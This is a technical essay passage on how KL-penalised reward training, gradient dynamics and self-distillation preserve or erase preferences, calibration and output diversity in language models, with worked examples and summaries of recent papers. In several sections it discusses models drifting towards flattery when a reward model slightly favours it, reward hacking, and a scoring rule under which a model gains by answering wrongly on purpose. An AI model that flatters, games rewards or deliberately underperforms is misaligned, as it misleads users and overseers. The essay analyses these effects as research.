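Pretraining is most useful for preferences that many people share and write about. If Ann and Ben start with the same model and neither appears in the training text, pretraining provides no information to distinguish their tastes. The model may have learned that people who write bluntly tend to welcome blunt replies, which would help it interpret Ann's messages, but the information about Ann would still come from those messages.

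Groups missing from the text pose a harder problem. Suppose a community that writes little online prefers gentle feedback, while most people who write online prefer candour. W0 carries no information about the community's preference, yet the policy may still lean towards candour. A policy that chose between the two at random would suit the community half the time, but one that leaned strongly towards candour would almost never suit it. The corrected bound does not capture this harm because it measures how much information a policy has, not how confidently the policy acts without any.

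Even when W0 contains a common preference, the policy may not act on it. Before Wen and colleagues applied their method, the Llama models often did no better than guessing on maths, truth and helpfulness, even with a carefully written prompt. The information was in their weights, but it did not govern their answers until they were trained on the labels. We can expect such gaps because pretraining teaches a model to reproduce what people write, including plenty of flattery that people don't want to read.

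Something therefore has to select the preferred behaviour. For a widely shared preference, a short description may be enough, as when Wen and colleagues asked which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest. People chose those words, and the pretrained model supplied their meaning. For Ann, a single bit would be enough to select candour or flattery, but it has to come from her because neither the shared weights nor the length-only scores contain it.

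## Does a penalty for leaving the reference policy protect what the reward ignores?

Suppose early tuning makes a policy favour candid answers, but the reward model scores only length. The KL penalty preserves this preference during reward training if candid and evasive answers get exactly the same score and training finds the optimal policy. If either condition fails, even slightly, the penalty may protect the preference very little.

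### The ideal policy

For a single prompt, the training objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where the sums run over all possible answers y and log is the natural logarithm. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))].

The quantities π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) would form a policy if they added up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives

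π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the only policy that maximises the objective. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this proof, while *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus. Both let π be any distribution over answers, but a real language model may not be able to represent every such distribution.

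For example, a user asks what the assistant thinks of a poem. The reference policy writes a candid review 60% of the time, a flattering one 30% of the time, and a reply that ignores the poem 10% of the time. The reward model scores both reviews 1 and the off-topic reply 0. At β = 0.5, optimisation multiplies each review's probability by e², or about 7.39, which gives 4.43 and 2.22, and leaves the off-topic reply at 0.10. Dividing by their total of 6.75 gives 0.657, 0.328 and 0.015. The off-topic reply has nearly disappeared, but the candid review is still exactly twice as likely as the flattering one.

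The table compares this policy with some alternatives.

| Policy | Candid | Flattering | Off topic | Average reward | KL from reference | J at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Ideal | 0.657 | 0.328 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.061 | 0.955 |
| Reviews only, 2:1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.947 |
| Reviews only, 1:1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0.164 | 0.918 |
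| Candid only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.511 | 0.745 |
| Flattering only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.204 | 0.398 |

Without the penalty, only the average reward counts, and the last four policies tie for first place, as does every other mixture of the two reviews. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the objective then has infinitely many best policies. Which one training reaches depends on where it starts and how the algorithm updates the weights. Dymetman notes that some recent work nevertheless recommends dropping the penalty when training models to reason at length.

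With rewards of 0 and 1, any penalty above zero is enough, in theory, to select a single ideal policy. As β shrinks towards 0, this policy approaches the 2:1 mixture of reviews. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, because it is the reference policy with the unrewarded answers removed. Of the policies that always earn the reward, it is the closest to the reference.

### Why tied answers keep their odds

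Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π\* as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the ideal policy is the posterior. In their derivation, scores are never above 0, so e^r can stand for a probability. If r(y) is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the ideal policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. For scores that are not log-probabilities, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the looser term "pseudo-likelihood".

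Dividing the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b, cancels Z:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · e^((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If a and b have the same score, the exponent is 0 and the last factor is 1, so the ratio between their probabilities is the same as in the reference policy for every β above 0. In Bayesian terms, evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well does not change the odds between them. Every pair of answers in a tie set keeps its reference ratio, so within the set the ideal policy is a scaled copy of the reference policy.

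Information in the initial weights can therefore survive reward training unchanged. Suppose the relative probabilities that the reference policy gives to candid and flattering answers carry 0.53 bits of information about whether people want candour. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the optimal policy carries the same 0.53 bits.

The reference policy is a prior over answers, not over what people want. If it invents a citation twice as often as it gives a real one, and the reward model scores the two answers equally, the ideal policy also invents citations twice as often as it gives real ones. The penalty preserves any preference the reference policy has between equally scored answers, good or bad, but can't add a preference if the reference policy has none.

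*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a defect. Mode collapse happens when a policy concentrates its probability on a few outputs even though others are equally good. When a program gives every correct solution the same reward, the ideal policy never makes a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one, and lowering β does not help. *SAGE* (2026) also criticises training under the penalty for neglecting rare solutions that deserve the reward.

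GX-Chen and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the rewards. They pick the good answer z that the reference policy writes most often, and set the reward of every other good answer y to

r(z) + β log(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)).

Rarer answers get larger bonuses, which exactly cancel the reference policy's lean. In the poem example, the flattering review would get a bonus of 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35, and both reviews would end up with a probability of 0.494. Equal probabilities make sense for two equally good proofs of a theorem. But if people prefer candid reviews and the reward model failed to record that, the reference policy's lean was the only trace of the preference, and the bonus erases it. Equal scores alone do not show whether two answers are equally good or the reward model missed a difference between them.

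Even with exact ties, the penalty does not preserve the overall share of candid answers. Suppose the reference policy's answers are 40% short and candid, 10% short and flattering, 10% long and candid, and 40% long and flattering. The reward model scores short answers 1 and long ones 0, and again β = 0.5. The ideal policy then writes short answers 88% of the time. It keeps the 4:1 ratio of candid to flattering answers among short answers and the 1:4 ratio among long ones, but the overall share of candid answers rises from 50% to 73%. If the reward model had scored long answers 1 and short ones 0, the share would have fallen to 27%. The reward does not depend on candour in either case, but short answers are more often candid in the reference policy, so changing the share of short answers also changes the share of candid ones.

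### When a tie is only approximate

A program that marks answers right or wrong produces exact ties all the time. A learned reward model outputs a number with many decimal places, so two different answers will almost never get exactly the same score. Suppose it scores the flattering review 1.1 and the candid one 1.0, perhaps because flattering reviews tend to have livelier wording. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 amounts to a prediction that 52.5% of people would choose the flattering review, which is barely better than a coin toss. The effect on the ideal policy depends on β:

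| β | Factor in favour of flattery | Candid : flattering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.8 : 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 : 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1 : 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 1 : 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 1 : 11,000 |

At β = 0.05, the reference policy's 2:1 preference for the candid review becomes a preference of nearly 4:1 for the flattering one. The two reviews are equally likely when β equals the score gap divided by the log of the reference ratio, here 0.1 / log 2, or about 0.144. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this condition in a small simulation with two good answers, a common one scoring 0.75 and a rarer one scoring 1. The formula predicted that the policy's preference would switch at a β of about 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

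To keep the 2:1 ratio within 10% of its original value at β = 0.05, the two scores would have to agree to within about 0.005, which corresponds to a predicted preference no stronger than 50.1% to 49.9%. Nobody trains reward models to that precision. Random errors in individual scores would partly cancel out across many candid and flattering answers, but a small bonus for every flattering answer would not. *GARDO* (2025) uses the same ratio formula to explain how diffusion models come to favour worse samples.

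Some developers also reset the reference policy during training by replacing it with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, for ideal policies, k rounds of such training have the same result as one round with β/k. In Bayesian terms, this amounts to updating on the same evidence k times. If two responses have exactly the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities never changes, because each round multiplies it by 1. But at β = 0.05, a reward gap of only 0.01 changes the ratio by a factor of 1.2 in one round and 7.4 after ten. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower β had equivalent effects on the reward model's scores, but the policies trained with resets did better on the true reward, so the formula for the ideal policy does not fully describe actual training.

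Under the penalty, the ideal policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference policy might write. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that this prevents mode collapse, but the probability can be too small to matter. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, two answers' scores differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. If the reference policy wrote both answers equally often, the ideal policy would write the higher-scoring one more than 10^43 times as often as the other, so in practice users would never see the lower-scoring one.

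### Why training may miss the ideal policy

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The target distribution may fail to capture what people want, as with a spurious score gap, or the trained policy may fail to match the target. The second failure can undo the protection of tied answers even when their scores are exactly equal.

One reason is that a small β makes the penalty for dropping an answer tiny. At β = 0.001, the ideal policy in the poem example has an objective of about 0.9999, and a policy that writes only candid reviews has 0.9995. If a policy has many equally likely good answers and stops giving half of them, its KL divergence rises by log 2, or about 0.69, which lowers the objective by only 0.0007 at the same β. Dropping those answers for no gain in reward would still make the policy worse than the ideal one. But if dropping them also prevents one more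 mistake in every thousand answers, the objective rises overall.

This trade-off matters when no available policy can match the ideal one. Dymetman compares two policies for a task with five possible outputs, three of which are valid. The first policy produces a valid output 93% of the time and distributes probability among the valid outputs almost exactly as the filtered model does. The second is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The first has the higher objective when β is large, but the second has the higher objective once β falls below about 0.06, because its 5-percentage-point advantage in validity then outweighs its larger penalty.

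Dymetman then trained a very small model to show the effect. The model writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns the reward if the first and last match. It sees only the previous symbol when it chooses the next, so it cannot see the first symbol when it writes the last. It therefore cannot reproduce the filtered model, which spreads its probability over all nine valid sequences, but it can still earn the reward reliably by repeating one symbol. At β = 0.2, the trained model wrote 000, 111 or 222 about 97% of the time. At β = 0.1, it wrote 000 alone 97% of the time. The six valid sequences that don't repeat a single symbol throughout hold about 49% of the filtered model's probability, but the trained model almost never wrote them.

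All the valid sequences earned the same reward, so the formula for the ideal policy would have preserved the ratios between their probabilities. Dymetman emphasises that the same small model could have come much closer to the filtered model. However, the closer policies he found produced valid sequences far less often, in one case only 39% of the time, so the collapse did increase validity, which the developer had asked for.

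A real language model predicts each word from all of the answer so far, so it does not have this limitation, but it may have others. To match the filtered model exactly, it would need to compute at every word how likely each possible continuation is to end in a rewarded answer. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checking programs, no standard language model can do this. He describes his argument that a small β leads to collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

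A training program may also apply a different penalty from the one in the formula. It cannot add up the KL divergence over every possible answer, so it estimates the penalty from the answers that the policy happens to write. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined four ways of doing this and found that only one gives, on average, the correct gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the weights. One faulty version computes how a change in the weights would alter the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) of each sampled answer, but ignores that the change would also affect which answers the policy writes. The resulting gradient averages zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect at any β. Training a Llama model this way was unstable at three of the four values of β that Shah and colleagues tried.

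The version in GRPO, the algorithm used in the random-reward experiments, also has a biased gradient, although it trained stably in these tests. GX-Chen and colleagues note that it may effectively estimate the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The standard penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's own answers, so an answer the policy no longer produces adds nothing to it. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's answers and grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving any one of them approaches zero.

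One might expect a forward penalty to protect ignored distinctions much better. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its ideal policy,

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Tied answers have the same denominator, so they keep their ratio here too. In the poem example at β = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.644, 0.322 and 0.034. Near ties remain fragile. With scores of 1.0 for the candid review and 1.1 for the flattering one, and β = 0.05, the 2:1 ratio turns into about 1:3, which is hardly better than the 1:3.7 under the standard penalty.

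Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured both divergences in a real training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems without a penalty until its accuracy on a set of competition problems peaked. They then continued training from the peak model, using it as the reference policy, with several values of β. With no penalty, accuracy began to fall at once. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall, and at β = 1 accuracy held steady but did not improve. After 100 further steps, runs with a higher β had a drastically lower reverse KL, but their forward KL was reduced much less.

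Huang and colleagues conclude that the policy was losing useful ways of solving problems and that the reverse KL barely penalised the loss. The gap between the two divergences is weak evidence for this on its own, because the forward KL also rises when a policy stops giving wrong answers. In the poem example at β = 0.05, the ideal policy has a reverse KL of about 0.1 and a forward KL of about 1.9, only because it almost never gives the off-topic reply. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the policy lost something useful, though it doesn't show what was lost.

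They attribute the loss to the "mode-seeking" nature of the reverse KL and cite GX-Chen and colleagues in support, but that paper argues that this common intuition comes from fitting distributions that are too simple for the target. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks will settle on one peak under the reverse KL and stretch across both under the forward KL. A flexible enough distribution can match both peaks under either KL. On this account, the standard penalty would preserve equally correct solutions in their original proportions unless the policy could not represent the ideal distribution or training failed to find it.

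Huang and colleagues prevented the decline by adding a correct answer from the reference policy to every group of answers the policy trained on. Sampling from the reference policy and keeping only the rewarded answers is the same as sampling from the filtered model, so the added answers keep the reference policy's proportions. If a developer did the same with the two poem reviews, about two thirds of the added answers would be candid, even though the reward model scores both kinds equally.

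## How does reward optimisation erase distinctions the pretrained model already made?

Reward training can widen the gap in probability between two answers even when both always earn the same reward. For example, a policy that initially writes more candid poem reviews than flattering ones may end up writing hardly any flattering ones, although the reward model scores both equally. This loss is consistent with the data-processing inequality but does not follow from it, so explaining it requires looking at how training changes the policy.

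### Why the more common answer gains

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that chooses from a fixed list of answers and has one adjustable number, z, for each. The softmax function, which language models also use to choose each word, turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_k).

Training continuously changes the numbers in the direction that most quickly raises the average reward, r̄ = Σ p_k r_k. This is gradient flow, here without a KL penalty.

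When z_i rises, p_i grows at the rate p_i(1 − p_i), and the probability of every other answer k falls at the rate p_i p_k. Multiplying each change by the answer's reward and adding up gives the effect on the average reward:

∂r̄/∂z_i = p_i (r_i − r̄) = p_i a_i.

Here a_i is the answer's advantage, its reward minus the average. Under gradient flow, z_i changes at exactly this rate. Since log(p_i/p_j) equals z_i − z_j, it follows that

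d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

A policy is trained on the answers it generates, so each advantage is multiplied by the probability of its answer. If two answers have the same positive advantage, the more probable one is generated more often and reinforced more.

Suppose a policy writes a candid review with probability 0.5, a flattering one with probability 0.3 and an off-topic reply with probability 0.2. Both reviews get a reward of 1, and the off-topic reply gets 0. The average reward is 0.8, so each review has an advantage of 0.2. The log of the ratio of the candid review's probability to the flattering one's grows at 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04 per unit of training time. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a policy that mixes several fixed ways of behaving. If two of them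 tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger initial share keeps growing relative to the other.

Sinha and colleagues go further and claim that the ratio grows exponentially. They argue that a steadily rising log-ratio means an exponentially rising ratio, and that the leader's growing probability speeds the process up. But the log-ratio does not rise steadily in this example. If q is the probability of the off-topic reply, the average reward is 1 − q and both reviews have an advantage of q. The log-ratio therefore grows at q times the difference between their probabilities, and q shrinks as training succeeds. Solving the equations gives these values:

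| Training time | Off-topic replies | Candid : flattering | Growth rate of the log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.7 : 1 | 0.04 |
| 63 | 1% | 3.8 : 1 | 0.006 |
| 570 | 0.1% | 9.5 : 1 | 0.0008 |
| 5,300 | 0.01% | 28 : 1 | 0.00009 |

Eventually q falls roughly as 1/(2t), and the ratio grows roughly as the square root of t. At a constant rate of 0.04, the ratio would have passed ten billion to one by time 570. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a matching bound: from a uniform start, the shortfall in reward is at most a constant divided by training time. So the flattering review disappears in the end, but ever more slowly. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that every policy that writes only correct answers is a stationary point of the objective, so the ratio would stop changing if the off-topic replies vanished completely.

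The multiplier can also favour a worse answer for a time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* reports a simulation in which a policy began with a 5% chance of choosing the best option and a 1% chance of choosing a slightly worse one, and came close to the optimum within 100 steps. When the two probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the worse option and took more than 7,000 steps to escape.

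Sinha and colleagues blame the objective of maximising expected reward, but the training rule matters as much. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the numbers z change. For a policy with a separate number for each answer, this removes the multiplier, so that z_i changes at the rate a_i and

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = a_i − a_j = r_i − r_j.

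This is 0 for the two reviews, and their ratio stays at 5:3 throughout. The off-topic reply still disappears, at an exponential rate. The objective is the same as before, so it cannot by itself cause the collapse. Sinha and colleagues also say that their equation holds under a KL penalty, provided the objective remains expected reward. But a penalty changes the objective, and the ideal policy under the new objective keeps tied answers at their reference ratio.

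Exact gradient flow widens the gap without destroying information, since someone who knew the rewards and the training time could work backwards from 28:1 to the original 5:3. Real training uses a limited number of sampled answers, so chance can put the flattering review ahead early on, and from then on the multiplier favours flattery. If the policy's slight lean towards candour was the only trace of what people prefer, training can erase or even reverse it.

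Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. The ratio then changes according to

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = (r_i − r_j) − (p_i − p_j) · Σ r_k,

which for the two reviews is −0.4 at the start, so the gap closes. Training ends with probabilities proportional to the rewards: one half for each review and none for the off-topic reply. The researchers tried this on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with puzzles that have many valid solutions. On a puzzle about cause and effect, the trained model found 44% of the valid solutions, compared with 16% after ordinary GRPO, and on a puzzle about stacking blocks it found 90% compared with 32%.

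This remedy would erase the policy's tendency towards candid reviews, as would the bonus for rare answers that GX-Chen and colleagues propose. Adding a constant to every score, which normally has no effect, would also change the policy. If a developer added 10, the rewards would be 11, 11 and 10, and the policy would write off-topic replies 31% of the time.

### How training damages calibration

A model is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gives a well-known early example of post-training damaging calibration. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but no longer did after post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds the same pattern in three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version tuned on demonstrations were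 better calibrated than one further trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. DPO does not use a separate reward model, so the damage can occur without one.

In these comparisons, confidence means the probability a model gives to its answers. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, the evidence in the training text makes one answer right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time. Pretraining teaches a model to match those frequencies, because that makes the text most probable. If a correct answer then earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a policy that matches the frequencies earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while one that always gives the first answer earns 0.6. Because the two answers are not tied, the reward favours always giving the first, and the policy's outputs then no longer show that the second is right 40% of the time.

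A model can also state its confidence in words, and here the reward does create a tie. "The first, 60% sure" and "the first, 99% sure" earn the same reward if the answer is right, and the same if it is wrong, so the reward gives the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average.

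Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a term that does. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and earns

correct − (c − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward comes to

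p² − (c − p)².

The second term is zero when the model states its confidence honestly, with c equal to p. The average reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model can be honest without losing accuracy. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 99% earns about 0.21.

This does not work with every penalty that favours honest forecasts. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded penalty avoids the problem if its weight is right.

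A pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained further on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the paragraphs needed for the answer were removed from many of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten confidence bands.

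| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model judging its confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Trained with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In a similar experiment on maths problems, the calibration error was 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.10 with the Brier term.

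The second row is what one would expect from a model that always claims to be certain. If it always said 100%, its calibration error would equal its share of wrong answers, which is 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other tests. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the pretrained model was barely better than chance at this, so there was little for reward training to erase, and the experiment is stronger evidence that the distinction can be restored than that reward training erases it.

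The Brier term adds information to the training signal because it compares each stated confidence with a known correct answer. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) instead takes this information from a pretrained model and needs no labelled answers. The method reduced calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4o, using Gemma-3-12B, and from 25.2% to 5.4% for a Llama model after supervised tuning and DPO. Pretrained models therefore hold usable information about when an answer is likely to be wrong. Because the correction to GPT-4o came from a different model, it does not show whether GPT-4o had lost that information or had stopped expressing it.

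### How much variety disappears, and when

Researchers noticed early on that post-trained models repeat themselves. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024) and found less variety in the answers, both to the same prompt and across different prompts.

Later work suggests that the reward may not be the only cause of lost diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through three training routes, whose intermediate versions are public. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

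| Route | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, trained to reason at length | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, trained to answer directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think route, most of the diversity disappeared as the model learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, leaving little for reinforcement learning to remove later. Some effects of reinforcement learning were much larger than the averages suggest. In the Instruct route, one stage of it removed 37% of the pretrained model's diversity on school maths problems. RL-Zero retained 93% of the diversity, but partly because training had hardly changed the model on some tasks. It kept nearly all its diversity in story writing, which the reward did not cover, and its stories beat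 the pretrained model's only about half the time. The Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of such comparisons, with 63% less diversity.

Some diversity is lost because the model makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it came from correct answers becoming less diverse. On a set of short programming tasks, only 38% remained, and the rest came from the model writing fewer wrong programs.

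A narrower policy can also become less accurate. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study runs in which accuracy rises under right-or-wrong rewards and then drops abruptly. This happened with Qwen and Phi models, with several variants of GRPO, and with penalties for leaving the reference policy. They define a strategy as a group of answers that training strengthens or weakens together, and report that these groups correspond roughly to methods a person would recognise, such as two ways of solving a geometry problem.

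Their explanation combines two theorems. First, as long as accuracy has not collapsed, training will probably concentrate nearly all the probability for a given question on one strategy. Second, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate over a varied set of questions. If both hold, accuracy must eventually fall. Both theorems rest on assumptions about the size of training steps and the length of answers, and the second also requires that the questions have many different answers. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, strategies concentrated but accuracy did not collapse. The researchers also prove that a KL penalty cannot prevent concentration when one strategy's reward is high enough above the others, which already follows from the formula for the ideal policy.

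To keep several methods in use, Huang, Xu and Li prompted the model with four different methods for each training question and penalised any method that grew much faster than the others. On the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best ordinary training method, a difference of about four of the 30 problems. Prompting with the four methods but without the penalty left accuracy at 43.3% or lower, so the penalty seems to account for the gain.

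Self-distillation narrows a policy in another way. The model acts as its own teacher: a copy of it sees a correct answer to the question and then judges, word by word, a new attempt by the original. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives the ideal policy for such training. If the reference policy writes one correct answer k times as often as another, the ideal ratio is

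k · e^(d/(1 + β)),

where d measures how much more the example answers raise the teacher's probability for the first answer than for the second. Suppose k is 2, and seeing the examples triples the teacher's probability for the common answer but raises it by only half for the rare one. Then d is log 2, and the ratio becomes 4:1 without a KL penalty and 2.8:1 at β = 1. Common answers tend to have the larger increase, because the examples are themselves mostly common answers. Unlike the collapse under gradient flow, this narrowing belongs to the target of training, so a better training rule would not remove it.

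The same paper tests this with puzzles in which a small Qwen3 model had to find a path through a network with several correct routes, some shorter than others. The self-distilled model did well on ordinary puzzles at its first attempt, and extra attempts helped little. The difference between two equally good routes had seemed unimportant during training, but it mattered once the routes to one of the two possible destinations were cut. The self-distilled model then solved none of the puzzles, while models trained with GRPO could still solve some.

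### Erased or unexpressed?

A distinction that has disappeared from a model's usual answers may still appear when the prompt changes, or may remain only in the model's internal calculations. In either case, a developer can bring it back with a better prompt or a little training. If the distinction is no longer in the model at all, the developer has to get it from another source.

The simplest test is to ask for variety. In Verbalized Sampling, the user requests several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then draws one from the list. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar wording, which pushes the model towards its most typical answer, and requesting a list avoids this. The probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the technique with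 a plain request for all the answers to a question. On simple questions with many possible answers, a list of 50 from GPT-4o reached 90% coverage with the plain request and 84% when the user also requested probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 89% and 90%. With either request, the models could still produce far more answers than a single reply would suggest.

Changing the prompt does not always restore variety. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without first reasoning at length, which made their answers less accurate but hardly more varied. They conclude that training built the collapse into the weights and that changes at inference time alone cannot fix it. The first claim is plausible, since the answers stayed narrow in both formats. The second goes beyond the experiment, which tested only one change of format and did not ask the models for different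 answers.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, test directly whether a model can still take a side it no longer takes by default. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that favours personal choice and one that favours the group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 models towards one side and then gave them three kinds of task:

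- answer a question with no instruction about values;
- answer according to a stated value, even if it conflicts with the model's own recommendation;
- say which of the two options expresses that value.

With supervised training, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. Their ability to take the other side on request declined more gradually. The decline was larger with more training and, under RLHF and DPO, with a weaker KL penalty, and it extended to topics that the training questions didn't cover.

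When a model failed to take the other side, it usually also failed to say which option expressed that side. Dierking and colleagues call this a "can't" failure. In a "won't" failure, the model recognises the right option but does not choose it. Two other results suggest that the models still had the knowledge but did not express it, even though "can't" failures look like erasure. Some models that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for that side in their own words, although this ability also declined with more training. When the researchers trained the models only to recognise which option expressed which value, much of the ability to take either side returned, while the default answers mostly stayed the same.

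The training questions were all multiple choice, so a model may have learned to pick one kind of option whatever the question asks, which would look like a failure of recognition. The recovery is not conclusive either, because the recognition questions came with correct labels that could have retaught the distinction. Comparing how quickly these models recovered with how quickly a model without the distinction learned it would help to show whether they had kept the distinction or relearned it.

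A linear probe avoids a model's habits of answering because it uses the numbers inside the model as it processes a text. The probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that researchers fit to predict something, such as whether the model's answer is right. Several studies find that such a probe predicts a model's errors better than the model's stated confidence does. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe fitted on one set of trivia questions beat stated confidence on every measure and stayed fairly well calibrated on other factual questions. On maths problems, it could still rank answers by how likely they were to be right, but its probabilities were inaccurate.

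Language models process text in layers, and a probe's results depend on which layer it reads. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds this signal easiest to read in the middle layers, with calibration often worse near the output. That may explain why a probe did poorly in Damani and colleagues' experiment. They fitted it to the last layer of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, and on the six other tests its calibration error was 0.38, not much better than the model's own 0.46. This shows that the information was hard to read from that layer with a simple formula, but not whether it was present elsewhere.

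A successful probe shows that a linear rule can extract the information, which is a case of the usable information that Xu and colleagues define. But the researchers supplied the labels that connect the internal numbers to right and wrong answers, and the model may have no similar link between those numbers and its output. Researchers have to change an internal signal to test whether it affects what the model states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to find information about accuracy and makes small additions to the internal numbers to shift the model's stated confidence.

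Neither method alone shows that a signal survived from pretraining, since later training could also have created it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares a model's internal states before and after calibration training. The results suggest that the pretrained model already had a signal of its likely errors, and that the training mainly improved how the model turned this signal into a stated confidence. After the training, most of the model's errors came with low confidence.

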